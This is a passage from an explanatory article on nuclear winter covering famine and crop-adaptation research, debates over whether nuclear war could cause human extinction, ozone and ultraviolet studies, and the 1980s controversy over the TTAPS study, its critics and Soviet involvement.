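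The largest uncertainty is the amount of soot, which is an input to the crop model. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, reports the estimates of more than 2 billion and more than 5 billion deaths alongside the much lower soot estimates from Reisner's group at Los Alamos. If Reisner is right about the fires, the famine from a war between India and Pakistan would be far smaller, however accurate the crop model is. The death toll in the 150 Tg case is uncertain for the same reason.

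The crop models are also in doubt, because nobody has seen modern farms lose sunlight so suddenly. In 2025 the National Academies called for several groups to run their crop models on the same scenarios, and for better data on food stocks and supply chains.

### Growing food under a darker sky

Researchers who study emergency food object that people would not keep planting the same crops while they starved. The simplest response is to change what farmers grow and where. Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Agriculture to Climate Catastrophes*, simulated maize at more than 38,000 sites and found that the worst nuclear winter would cut world production by about 80 percent. Switching to varieties that ripen faster in cool weather raised production by about 10 percent compared with making no change, but most of the loss remained.

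Replacing maize with hardier crops could help more. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself on frost-resistant crops, such as wheat and carrots, if all its trade ended. At current levels of production, these crops would fall 26 percent short of the population's needs even without a nuclear winter, and 71 percent short in the most severe one, so farmers would have to grow more of them quickly. The study excludes food already waiting for export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat, which could help for a while.

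Researchers recently grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers that reproduced the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. Under simulated tropical conditions, at 18 to 20°C, all three produced usable crops, and the wheat yielded more than 2 tons per hectare. Under simulated temperate conditions, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight, a failure that the crop models behind current famine estimates leave out. Moving cool-weather crops towards the equator therefore looks promising, but tropical farmers would need the right seed and have to learn to grow unfamiliar crops in a climate nobody had experienced.

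Seaweed doesn't need farmland or fresh water. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (2024), Jehn and colleagues simulated how a fast-growing red seaweed would grow in the oceans after a war that produced 150 Tg of soot. It still grew well in the tropics, partly because the surface water cooled and mixed with deeper water, which brought up nutrients. They calculated that farms could supply the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months. But that total includes animal feed and biofuel, because people can eat only a limited amount of seaweed. It also assumes that people could build the farms and supply the ropes and boats very quickly.

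Factories could make some food without sunlight. Bacteria can live on natural gas or hydrogen and turn it into protein, and enzymes can break down wood and straw into sugar. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods and cold-tolerant crops for a scenario with 150 Tg of soot. Its calculations depend on how much industry, energy supply and trade survive. The chemistry is well understood, but after a full nuclear exchange many of the factories and engineers needed to expand production would be in the countries under attack.

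Trade could make the biggest difference, because some countries would have more food than they needed. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a combination of rationing, fewer livestock, crop relocation and emergency foods could prevent much of the famine even in a severe nuclear winter, if countries continued to trade.

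Survivors might not have been able to rely on imported food. In 1975 the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned that damaged industrial countries would compete with poor ones for the same supplies. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (2025), by Jehn and colleagues, tested a case with 37 Tg of soot and found that most countries would lose between half and all of their imports of the main grains and soybeans. Many of the largest exporters are in the regions that would cool most, so they would have little to sell even if they wanted to help. Surviving exporters further south might keep their food at home.

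Emergency foods would also take time to produce. Even on the optimistic schedule, seaweed would take longer than the 113 days that India's middling grain stores would have lasted in 1980. Governments would need to ration food and stop feeding grain to animals within weeks, probably before they knew how long the cold would last.

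## Could humanity or complex life have died out?

In the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, more than a billion people still had food at the end of the second year. Some writers have thought that a full exchange could kill everyone. The danger they feared most was fallout in the 1950s, ozone loss in the 1970s, and the combined effects of cold, darkness and radiation after 1983.

### From fallout to ozone

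Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) made the idea of extinction by fallout famous. In it, a war has killed everyone in the northern hemisphere, and the people of Melbourne wait for the winds to carry the radioactivity south and kill them too.

The countries in Shute's novel fight with cobalt bombs. Neutrons from such a bomb turn the cobalt in its casing into cobalt-60, which takes just over five years to lose half its radioactivity, so it could spread around the world while still dangerous. There is no evidence that either superpower had cobalt bombs. Fallout from ordinary nuclear weapons fades much faster, and after two weeks it is about a thousandth as intense as after one hour. The National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1975 that worldwide fallout from a 10,000-megaton war would give each person in the southern hemisphere little more than one rem over 20 to 30 years. Even ten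 times that dose would be far below lethal.

The journalist Jonathan Schell therefore looked for a different cause. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) based his case mainly on ozone. Life spread onto land only after an ozone layer had formed, so he asked whether losing much of the layer might make the land uninhabitable again. He relied on the Academy's 1975 estimates of ozone loss. At the highest estimate, a 70 percent loss, people outdoors would suffer incapacitating sunburn within ten minutes. People could protect their eyes with goggles, but ultraviolet light would blind animals, and blind insects would no longer pollinate plants. Schell also described an experiment with a single-celled alga that dives when the Sun comes out. It normally gets deep enough in time, but with 16 percent less ozone the ultraviolet light kills it on the way down.

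Schell thought it would be wrong either to call extinction certain or to rule it out. Much of his argument rested on how little scientists knew. They had failed to foresee how far fallout would spread from a test at Bikini in 1954, and had overlooked the danger to ozone until the 1970s. They could not check for further surprises by experiment, because there is only one Earth. Crutzen and Birks soon proved him right about surprises when they pointed out the effect of smoke. But unknown effects make every forecast less certain, including forecasts of extinction, and they don't show how likely extinction is.

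Brian Martin, an Australian physicist who studied the stratosphere and was active in the peace movement, replied to Schell point by point in *The fate of extinction arguments* (Martin, 1983). He noted that the move to smaller warheads had already reduced the threat to the ozone layer, and that sunlight at the equator passes through only about half as much ozone as in the mid-latitudes, yet people and animals there do not seem to go blind more often. This is a good answer to the prediction of mass blindness, but it is less convincing for plants and plankton adapted to weaker ultraviolet light, because a sudden increase might kill them.

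### Three claims about extinction

In April 1983 about 40 biologists met to consider how the cold and darkness predicted in the TTAPS study would affect living things. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 co-authors, including Sagan, published the resulting paper in Science alongside the climate study. Sagan reprinted its conclusions in Foreign Affairs, and they include three separate claims.

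| Claim | How confident the biologists were |
|---|---|
| A mass extinction of plants and animals, at least as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs | Conditions severe enough to cause it were "likely" in almost any realistic war between the superpowers |
| No human survivors in the northern hemisphere | Eventually there "might be" none |
| No humans anywhere | The possibility "cannot be excluded" |

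The biologists did not claim that all complex life would end. Seitz (1986) was attacking a stronger claim than theirs when he described the theory to Wall Street Journal readers, in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, as a prediction of "life-extinguishing" darkness.

The case for a mass extinction depended heavily on the tropics. About two thirds of all species live within 25 degrees of the equator, where temperatures change little during the year. Sagan noted that tropical species had tended to suffer most in earlier mass extinctions. Darkness would also starve the plankton at the base of the ocean's food chain. Once the sky cleared, ultraviolet light might be 200 to 400 percent stronger than normal. Birds are more sensitive to radiation than the insects they eat, so insect pests might multiply and spread disease.

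The biologists expected these stresses to do more harm together than separately. That is plausible, but Sagan acknowledged that nobody had tested the combination, even in an aquarium. Later climate models also showed less cooling in the tropics than further north, though perhaps still enough to kill a great many plants that had never been exposed to frost.

The claim about the northern hemisphere is harder to defend. Many people would never receive any of the grain stored in the United States. But for nobody to survive, food would have to run out everywhere, including on farms beside full grain silos and in Icelandic fishing villages.

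### The dinosaurs and the asteroid

Scientists still compare nuclear war with the asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago and wiped out about 75 percent of known species. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces a lecture by Brian Toon at Stanford University, calls the effects of the impact "physically similar, but more extreme". According to the announcement, a nuclear war could kill nearly everyone on the planet.

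The impact released roughly 100 million megatons of energy, or 20,000 times the yield of the TTAPS baseline war. Soot is a better basis for comparison because the effect on the climate depends much more on what burns than on the size of the explosion. In 2017, Charles Bardeen, Toon and two colleagues simulated the climate after the impact, using an estimate of 15,000 Tg of soot from worldwide fires. The table compares their results with those of Coupe and colleagues for a war between the United States and Russia.

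| | Asteroid impact | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Soot | 15,000 Tg | 150 Tg |
| Sunlight at the surface | Too little for photosynthesis for more than a year | 30 to 40 percent of normal in the first six months |
| Cooling of the land | Up to 28°C | At least 20°C in much of North America and Eurasia |

The northern continents become similarly cold after the war and after the impact, because extra soot adds little cooling once most of the sunlight is gone. The main difference is how dark it gets. After the war, plants in warmer places could keep growing slowly, but after the impact almost nothing could grow anywhere.

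Complex life survived the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, including birds, small mammals, turtles, crocodiles and frogs, and many plants grew back from seeds, spores or roots. Schell accepted that the geological record does not support the fear that a sudden shock could end all life. The impact's 15,000 Tg of soot did not end complex life, so the roughly one-hundredth of that amount expected from a full nuclear exchange almost certainly would not.

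A mass extinction is harder to rule out, but the hundredfold difference in soot is a good reason to doubt that it would match the one that killed the dinosaurs. The Toba volcano in Sumatra may have cooled the world by several degrees about 74,000 years ago, and no obvious wave of extinctions followed. But many species now survive only in small areas of forest or wetland, and hungry people would hunt animals and cut down trees for fuel. A full exchange could therefore destroy many species without coming close to the 75 percent lost in the dinosaur extinction.

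The asteroid impact 66 million years ago is a mixed precedent for humans. Apart from some relatives of crocodiles, almost no land animal heavier than about 25 kilograms survived it. Humans are larger than that and need a lot of food, but unlike the dinosaurs, they can store grain, light fires and fish from boats.

### Ozone after the smoke clears

By 1983 the move to smaller warheads seemed to have removed most of the danger to the ozone layer. Recent climate modelling has revived the concern, because soot heats the stratosphere as it absorbs sunlight, and the heat speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. Even small bombs could therefore badly damage the layer if they burned enough cities.

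In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used such models to estimate the effect on people. They concentrated on UV-B, the part of sunlight that causes most sunburn. The smaller war in the table is between India and Pakistan, and the larger is between the United States and Russia.

| | 5 Tg of soot | 150 Tg of soot |
|---|---|---|
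| Greatest worldwide loss of ozone | About 25 to 40 percent | About 75 percent |
| UV-B soon after the war | Rises | Falls by about 90 percent within six months |
| Greatest increase in UV-B | About 20 to 55 percent | About 40 percent, after eight to nine years |
| Skin cancer deaths in the first 10 to 15 years | 5,300 to 9,800 more than normal | 8,500 fewer than normal |

After the larger war, soot blocks ultraviolet light along with other sunlight, so the danger comes only when the sky has cleared but the ozone has not yet recovered. The ultraviolet index then exceeds 35 in the tropics, where WHO classes anything above 11 as extreme. The estimates of cancer deaths assume that the population stays at its 2000 level, with no losses from war or famine, and that people go outdoors as usual. Even so, the estimated deaths are a tiny fraction of those from famine.

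These results partly support Schell's ten-minute limit. Xu and colleagues estimate that in the worst years, light-skinned people in Europe, North America and China would begin to redden after about ten minutes outdoors without protection. Schell, however, was describing a burn that would disable people. Hats and clothing would prevent much of the harm.

The effect on crops and wildlife may matter more, but Xu and colleagues did not estimate it. The ultraviolet light would be strongest just as fields were recovering from the cold. They cite a simulation in which UV-B rose to about 1.5 times its normal level some years after the asteroid impact, so life as a whole has probably survived something similar.

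A smaller nuclear war could destroy more ozone than a larger one. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports simulations by Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal and her colleagues. In their model, 5 Tg of soot from a war between India and Pakistan damaged the ozone layer more than 16 Tg from a war between the United States and Russia. Rising tropical air carried the pollution from the smaller war higher, where it stayed longer and spread more widely. Ultraviolet levels rose by up to 30 percent even in parts of the tropics.

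### Who would be left?

Before he answered Schell, Martin challenged the belief that a nuclear war would kill nearly everyone. In *Critique of nuclear extinction*, Martin (1982) allowed for as many as several hundred million deaths from hunger and disease, in addition to those the weapons would cause directly. He estimated that about 4 billion people would still survive, most of them in Latin America, Africa, southern Asia and other regions that he did not expect anyone to bomb.

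He also explained what was wrong with the popular idea of "overkill", the supposed ability to kill everyone on Earth several times over. By his figures, the Hiroshima bomb killed about ten people for each ton of explosive power. At that rate, 6,500 megatons would kill 65 billion people, more than 12 times the world's population. But a bomb a thousand times as powerful could have killed at most the 250,000 or so people who were in Hiroshima, and at that rate 6,500 megatons would kill only 125 million. The gap between the two totals shows that multiplying up from a single city does not give a sensible forecast.

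Martin wrote before the nuclear winter calculation and accepted that smoke might ruin a season's crops, but he expected most of the resulting deaths to occur in heavily bombed countries. SCOPE's famine estimates showed that this was far too optimistic. His figure of 4 billion survivors is out of date, but the case against extinction requires only that some people survive somewhere.

In 1986 two leading climate modellers, Thompson and Schneider, wrote in Foreign Affairs that the global apocalyptic conclusions of the original theory now had "a vanishingly low level of probability". Recent simulations show much longer winters than theirs did, but they also show some countries still having enough food.

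Most of those countries are in the southern hemisphere or surrounded by sea, which would keep them warmer. Few islands in the South Pacific would be worth targeting. Preddey, Kjellström and colleagues examined the subject for New Zealand's Commission for the Future in *Future Contingencies 4. Nuclear Disaster* (1982), before the discovery about smoke. In *Island Refuges for Surviving Nuclear Winter and Other Abrupt Sunlight-Reducing Catastrophes* (2022), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island countries. They thought that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could probably feed their people even after a severe nuclear winter. Australia had the most food to spare, but its alliance with the United States made it a more likely target.

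Schell doubted that neutral countries would be safe. He imagined the surviving leaders of the ruined superpowers using their last missiles on Australia, Mexico or Nigeria, to stop the other side's friends from dominating what remained. Sagan cited studies in which more than 100 megatons fell on targets near the equator or further south. Such attacks could destroy governments and cities, but killing everyone on every farm and island would take far more.

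Extinction would require nearly everyone to die. If only one person in a million had survived in 1983, there would still have been nearly 5,000 people, although they might have been too scattered to find one another. If 1,000 separate communities remained, each with an independent 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would disappear would be about 1 in 23,000. Their fates would not be fully independent, since they would share the same sky. Extinction would therefore need a cause that could kill people in every kind of place, including those with warm seas and stored food. Neither fallout nor ultraviolet light seems able to do so, and the cold in the models is not severe enough everywhere.

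### Recent estimates of the risk

Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked on the 2007 simulations with Robock, put the chance that 150 Tg of soot would kill everyone at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. He reasoned that our ancestors had lived through many eruptions like Toba's with far less technology. Such a low estimate is hard to rely on, because the chance of an error in the models, or of some overlooked effect, may be greater.

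In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies predictions, asked specialists and people with good forecasting records about the risks up to 2100. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

| Median estimate | Specialists | Experienced forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 8 percent | 4 percent |
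| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.55 percent | 0.074 percent |

Dividing the second row by the first suggests, very roughly, that the specialists expected one nuclear catastrophe in 15 to end in extinction, and the forecasters one in 50. These are informed guesses, and they cover weapons that do not yet exist. A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that today's arsenals were very unlikely to cause extinction directly. But the world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War, and today's larger economy could pay for many more.

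Some headlines imply better evidence than there is. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports on a commission of 37 experts that the medical journal The Lancet set up to compare 17 global threats. The commission estimated how many years of healthy life people could lose to each threat in its best and worst cases. These estimates are useful for setting priorities, but they don't measure the probability of extinction.

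### Why would extinction be worse than collapse?

Several hundred million deaths and the death of everyone differ by about a factor of ten. Sagan thought that this comparison missed most of the loss, because extinction would also prevent the birth of all future generations. He assumed a steady population of about 5 billion, an average life of 100 years, and another ten million years for the species:

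5 billion people × (10 million years ÷ 100 years) = 500 trillion people

Dividing this by 500 million deaths gives a million, so he concluded that extinction had stakes a million times greater than a war that "only" killed hundreds of millions. He also counted the loss of culture and science, and of everything earlier generations had done for their descendants.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people would say the opposite. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth may stay habitable for at least another billion years, so human history may have barely begun. His argument did not depend only on adding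 up happiness, because people who care most about science, art or progress towards a just world would also lose nearly everything they hope for if humanity died out.

Parfit assumes that the surviving 1 percent, about 50 million people in the 1980s, could eventually rebuild. If they could not, a war that killed 99 percent of people would be much closer in badness to one that killed everyone.

This reasoning makes even tiny risks important. At the bottom of Oman's range, a full exchange has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing 500 trillion lives, an average loss of 5 billion, which is roughly the world's population in the 1980s and about ten times the number the weapons might have killed directly. Economists have usually put a much lower value on the future. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham cites Richard Posner's "very conservative" 2004 estimate that extinction would cost $600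 trillion, or little more than a dollar for each of Sagan's future people.

### Objections

Schell went further than Sagan and called the loss infinite. Since "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", he thought people should treat even a small risk of extinction as if it were a certainty. But by that reasoning, any two policies that carry some risk would be equally bad, even if one were a thousand times more dangerous. Sagan's finite number avoids this problem but depends on his guess of ten million years. If humanity would otherwise last only 10,000 years, the stakes are a thousand times greater instead of a million.

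A deeper objection is that people who are never born lose nothing. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) considers a third child she could have had but did not. It is hard to say that this child is worse off, and the same applies to 500 trillion people who never exist. Roberts also discusses antinatalists, who hold that it would be wrong to continue the species even if all future people would be happy.

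Parfit rejected the principle that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. In a talk, he described a choice between two policies that would lead to different people being born in later centuries. The cheaper policy eventually ruins the lives of those born under it. They would not have existed under the other policy, so they have no better life to compare with their own. The principle therefore implies that choosing the cheaper policy is not wrong, which Parfit thought was clearly false. His example is a strong reason to care about people who will exist, but it does not show that failing to create happy people is also a loss, which Sagan's arithmetic requires.

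Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, raised a different difficulty in *The End of the Future*, his review of Schell's book in the London Review of Books. Suppose that humanity could settle a second planet and double the number of people who will ever live. If the value of the future lies in the number of good lives, then staying on Earth would be as bad as extinction, because it would prevent just as many lives, but hardly anyone believes that. McMahan still thought future generations mattered a great deal, and in McMahan (1986) he called the effect on them perhaps the most important thing missing from the argument over whether it was better to be "red or dead".

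Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal*, suggested that concern for the future should rest on a commitment to humanity as a vast shared project, instead of on a sum of separate lives. Extinction would end that project, but leaving a second planet empty would not. This explains why extinction seems different in kind from a smaller population, though it doesn't provide a figure like Sagan's million.

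Martin objected on political grounds because he thought that fear of extinction made people feel helpless and left the peace movement unprepared for a war that most of humanity would survive. In 1984 he repeated the argument in the newsletter of Scientists Against Nuclear Arms. The climate scientist Barrie Pittock replied there in *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (1984) that phrases such as "doomsday beliefs" were disrespectful to sincere and thoughtful people. Martin answered that stressing extinction might not help the antiwar cause, however likely extinction was.

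People who agreed that humanity would survive could also disagree completely about the war. In October 1982 The Press in New Zealand reported that Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the American hydrogen bomb, believed that survivors would outnumber victims and that life on Earth would continue. Another scientist, McCahon (1982), accepted both statements in *Nuclear warfare*, a letter to the newspaper, but added that up to half of the world's people would be murdered.

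## Was nuclear winter science or advocacy?

The 1983 calculation was atmospheric science, and its best-known author, Carl Sagan, immediately used it to argue for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Critics replied that politics had shaped the result, and a Russian defector later claimed that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had invented the idea. Later research could test the objections to the physics but could not show whether the authors had behaved properly.

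### The announcement of 1983

The organisers of the April meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, kept reporters out, saying they wanted to avoid sensationalism and premature disclosure. In *Nuclear winter: science and politics*, Martin (1988) reports the recollection of Michael MacCracken, the Livermore climate modeller, that the draft's baseline was originally a war of 10,000 megatons. After hearing the comments, the group corrected a factor-of-two error in the smoke density and cut the war to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted cold stayed the same. The cut is less suspicious than it may look, because the smaller war was closer to the 5,750 megatons in Ambio's scenario, and authors who wanted the most frightening result could have kept the larger one.

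Three of the five authors worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director feared antagonising the Reagan administration. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, the director dropped his objections to the work after Sagan intervened. By the same account, Sagan contributed little of the science, but his colleagues needed someone famous enough to withstand the controversy.

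Sagan's article in Parade appeared on Sunday 30 October. Estimates of the magazine's reach run from more than 10 million to 50 million people. The next morning, a two-day conference opened in Washington before about 600 scientists and environmentalists. Sagan told them he wished his subject were only a Halloween ghost story, "something invented to frighten children for a day", as Fellman reports in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. Four Soviet scientists joined by satellite from Moscow and said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. The climate and biology papers followed in Science on 23 December, and Sagan's policy article appeared in Foreign Affairs about a week later.

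### Publicity before publication

The conference organisers had hired a public relations agency, Porter Novelli, in April. Maccabee (1985), a physician and civil defence advocate writing in the magazine Reason, put the cost of the campaign at $100,000. The agency's chairman thought the American invasion of Grenada, a few days before the conference, had helped the campaign, because reporters came back from the island with little to write about and needed another story.

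Maccabee thought this order of events resembled stock market manipulation more than honest inquiry. It also meant that for almost eight weeks the public had the conclusions while most scientists had no paper to check them against. Even after publication, Seitz complained that 136 pages of supporting data were missing from the Science article, which referred readers to a document "in preparation".

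Sagan answered that peer review was essential and that the group had delayed its announcement because of it. The group later defended the review in letters to the press and pointed to other studies that had confirmed its work. Sagan believed that a journal article alone would not change the minds of officials who thought a nuclear war was survivable, so he wanted the public to hear the warning too.

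The draft had received more scrutiny than most papers do, so the critics were wrong to suggest that the group had avoided review. But the organisers had chosen the reviewers, and by Seitz's account Sagan refused to release the transcript of the meeting. The critics were also right that outsiders needed the missing data.

### Teller: too early to say

Edward Teller called the findings "premature" in November 1983. Time reported that his colleagues at Livermore thought Sagan and Ehrlich might be overstating the effects by a factor of two or three.

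Teller doubted that smoke could stay in the lower atmosphere for weeks or months. His main physical argument was that the atmosphere holds at least 10,000 times as much water as the smoke in the TTAPS baseline, and that evaporation and rain replace all that water in about a week. Supporters of the theory replied that warm smoke over cold ground would suppress the rain. Later models partly supported both arguments.

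His laboratory's own work gave him less support than his public statements suggest. In an internal 1983 study, Livermore scientists found that a nuclear exchange could cool continental land by up to 30°C. Portside reported in 2024 that the study had only recently become public. It used much the same early assumptions as other studies, so it only weakly confirms the temperature estimate, but it shows that weapons scientists also took the effect seriously.

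Calling nuclear winter "premature" was partly a judgement about the burden of proof. Martin observed that the theory's supporters thought they had to show that a catastrophe was possible, while the critics wanted to know the most likely outcome. A person could reasonably think the evidence justified a warning even if it was too weak to support a forecast.

### Seitz: a shrinking catastrophe

Russell Seitz, then a visiting scholar at Harvard, argued that the predicted cooling became milder with each improvement in the models. He mocked the planet in the original model as a "bone-dry billiard ball" and pointed out that by 1986 the climate modeller Stephen Schneider expected July temperatures above 10°C in the middle of the United States after a 6,500-megaton war.

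This was a fair description of the first three years of research. In January 1990 the New York Times reported that the TTAPS authors acknowledged they had overestimated the severity of nuclear winter. Seitz reproduced the article in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016). But the trend toward milder estimates did not continue. The models of 2007 and 2019 produced a longer winter than anyone had predicted in 1983, though these models started with all the smoke high in the atmosphere.

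Some of his other arguments were poor. He compared the theory's chain of assumptions to 40 coin tosses that all had to come up heads, which would give it a chance of about one in a trillion. But an error in the smoke estimate would change the amount of cooling, not eliminate it. In a 2011 letter to Nature, he contrasted the original theory's 25 degrees below zero with a recent estimate of only a few degrees of cooling, but the recent estimate was for a war between India and Pakistan that would produce a small fraction of the smoke.

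Seitz also quoted eminent scientists who had been scathing in private, and Martin wrote to them to check.

| Scientist | Quotation in Seitz's article | Reply to Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Freeman Dyson | "an absolutely atrocious piece of science" | Did not believe he had said it, but could not prove it |
| Richard Feynman | The authors did not know what they were talking about | Could not remember the exact words |
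| Victor Weisskopf | "The science is terrible" | May have said "unreliable", and thought the theory plausible but unproven |
| Jonathan Katz | "Humbug" | Confirmed it |

Seitz also quoted a Soviet scientist who had supposedly told the group at the Cambridge meeting that they were "playing with toys". The TTAPS authors wrote to the Wall Street Journal that Seitz's source, the MIT physicist Kosta Tsipis, flatly denied the story. Tsipis's own memo was less clear-cut. In it, he wrote that a Russian had objected to using climate models as if the war itself would not disturb the atmosphere, but that the discussion was about one-dimensional models. Tsipis and Sagan had agreed on a simpler denial for newspaper readers, and the published letter simplified it further.

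Turco also attacked Seitz personally, calling him a stock investment consultant who was dabbling in atmospheric physics and had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed scientific work. Martin found that Seitz had been director of technology assessment at an investment firm and had published peer-reviewed research. Turco's remarks did not address Seitz's best point, which was about the models.

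### Singer: assumptions chosen for the result

Fred Singer made the most serious accusation. Writing years later for the Independent Institute, he called the theory "politics disguised as science" and said the scientists behind it had contrived it to produce the result they wanted. He argued that this result required smoke that was just thick enough, covered the whole Earth and lasted for many months.

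Martin's analysis supports part of this. The authors offered no detailed military reason for any of their war scenarios, most of which produced similar amounts of soot. A wider range would have shown readers how much the result depended on the targets. Ehrlich and the other biologists based their work on the severe 10,000-megaton case and applied land temperatures to the whole globe. They wrote that decision-makers should know about the scenarios most likely to have long-term effects. That is a reasonable basis for a warning, but a bad way to estimate what will probably happen.

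The study leaned towards bad cases, but Singer gave no evidence that anyone had rigged its result. Its published cases included mild ones in which no cities burned. Later models that calculated where the smoke would go still produced severe cooling when they started with enough of it. Singer thought that water thrown up by the explosions would form high clouds and cause an initial "nuclear summer", but every three-dimensional model of a large summer war showed the northern continents cooling. He was right about the Kuwait oil fires, but they were a poor test of what would happen when a city burned.

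### Which physical objections held up?

The critics made several objections that later research could check.

| Objection | What later work found |
|---|---|
| The model left out the warmth of the oceans | Correct. Including oceans and winds roughly halved the cooling of mid-latitude land |
| Real smoke would be patchy | Correct for the first weeks, but in one model it had spread almost evenly after about a month |
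| Forests would produce much less smoke | Correct. Forest fires contribute very little to later estimates |
| Rain would wash the smoke out | Partly correct. Rain removed half or more in some models, but sunlight lifted part of the rest |
| Smoke would not reach the stratosphere | Wrong for the most intense fires, as recent wildfires have shown |
| The volcano Tambora threw up a similar mass of particles and caused only mild cooling | Misleading, because soot absorbs far more sunlight than volcanic particles |

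The critics' strongest objection was to the simplicity of the 1983 climate model. Their doubts about how much soot would rise from burning cities are still unresolved. Few of them built their own models, so they could more easily show that the calculation was uncertain than that the danger was small.

### How politics shaped the questions

Seitz's political objection was that a network of foundations and disarmament groups had wanted a new horror to publicise, and that the resulting fear would weaken NATO. Two dozen foundations did support the campaign. Their motives are a good reason to check the assumptions carefully, but they don't determine whether the physics is right.

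Martin thought politics had influenced the subject from the beginning. Ambio planned the special issue for which Crutzen and Birks wrote about smoke amid the peace movement's revival in the early 1980s. Nuclear war's threat to the ozone layer had received little attention in the mid-1970s, when the movement was weak. Military funding had also shaped what scientists knew about nuclear war for decades. Military researchers had studied the effects that mattered for winning or deterring a war, such as blast, and had less reason to look for a global effect that would harm both sides.

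The critics had political commitments too. Teller was a leading supporter of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for missile defences, and nuclear winter threatened the case for it. A group of physicists and astronomers set up the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to promote the plan. Sagan's personality also made him an easy target. The columnist William F. Buckley joked that Sagan was "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me", according to Lawrence Badash, a historian of science who wrote a book about the controversy.

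Both camps preferred to present themselves as purely scientific. The Washington conference excluded policy from its programme, but the exclusion was hard to maintain. When the consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a successful first strike would be suicidal, Sagan called this a policy question, then explained that "Nation A" would probably have killed itself by attacking "Nation B", even if B never fired back.

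Martin, himself a peace activist, also wrote that activists who had learned to question military experts had accepted the nuclear winter scientists uncritically.

### The Soviet contribution

Vladimir Aleksandrov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had learned climate modelling largely in the United States, where he first worked in 1978. He adapted an American model to run on a Soviet computer, which took 40 hours to simulate a year. An American Cray-1 could have done it in about eight minutes. He attended the Cambridge meeting in April 1983, and by August he and Stenchikov had finished their three-dimensional study.

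American intelligence agencies were unimpressed. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) credits the two men with "modest conceptual advances", first for using a three-dimensional model and then for letting the smoke move. But they had treated dust as smoke and assumed that the mixture absorbed all the sunlight, an assumption equivalent to about 700 Tg of smoke. In their model, the United States cooled by about 40°C, compared with around 10°C in similar Western studies.

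The assessment concluded that the Soviet work had repeated the American result more than it had verified it. That is right about the data and the model's origin but a little harsh about the method, since a model with winds and oceans could test something TTAPS could not. Turco and Starley Thompson of NCAR at first dismissed the Soviet model as weak and primitive, but later praised it as pioneering and said it shared the weaknesses of all the other models.

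The Soviet atmospheric physicist Georgiy Golitsyn took up nuclear winter after reading Ambio and published his own work in 1985. Among Soviet critics, the climatologist Mikhail Budyko complained of too much duplication, and Kirill Kondratyev, a specialist in atmospheric particles, thought Aleksandrov had gone far beyond what his limited work could justify.

The Soviet government used the theory abroad. Aleksandrov spoke in the US Senate and helped prepare a report for the Pope. In April 1984 he told a Soviet news agency that a nuclear war of any size would end the human race or reduce it to a level "lower than prehistoric". The CIA found that Soviet scientists privately admitted large uncertainties, and that foreign guests sometimes arrived at conferences to find a final statement already drafted. Soviet media blamed the United States for the arms race and left out Moscow's resistance to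 deep cuts. In *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*, a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, Goure (1985) also concluded that Soviet scientists had borrowed Western worst-case scenarios for propaganda. At home, the authorities prosecuted Vladimir Brodsky, a member of an independent peace group.

These American reports came from one side of the Cold War, but they are specific about the errors. They are not evidence against the theory itself, which the CIA expressly avoided judging in its assessment.

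### The disappearance of Aleksandrov

Aleksandrov vanished in Madrid on 31 March 1985, on his way home from a conference of nuclear-free towns in Córdoba. Revkin (1986) reconstructed his last days in *The Curious Case of Vladimir Alexandrov*, written for Science Digest. After half an hour at the Soviet embassy, Aleksandrov began drinking heavily, which his American friends had never seen him do. He gave a short, dull talk and missed a press conference. Two drivers then took him back to Madrid. He asked to go to the airport, but they had instructions to take him to the embassy.

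A conference official first said he had tried to get out of the moving car and had run from the embassy with an official chasing him. She later said he had walked away and someone had persuaded him to return. Hotel staff nearby said he went out drunk at about 11 that night. The embassy did not formally request a search until July.

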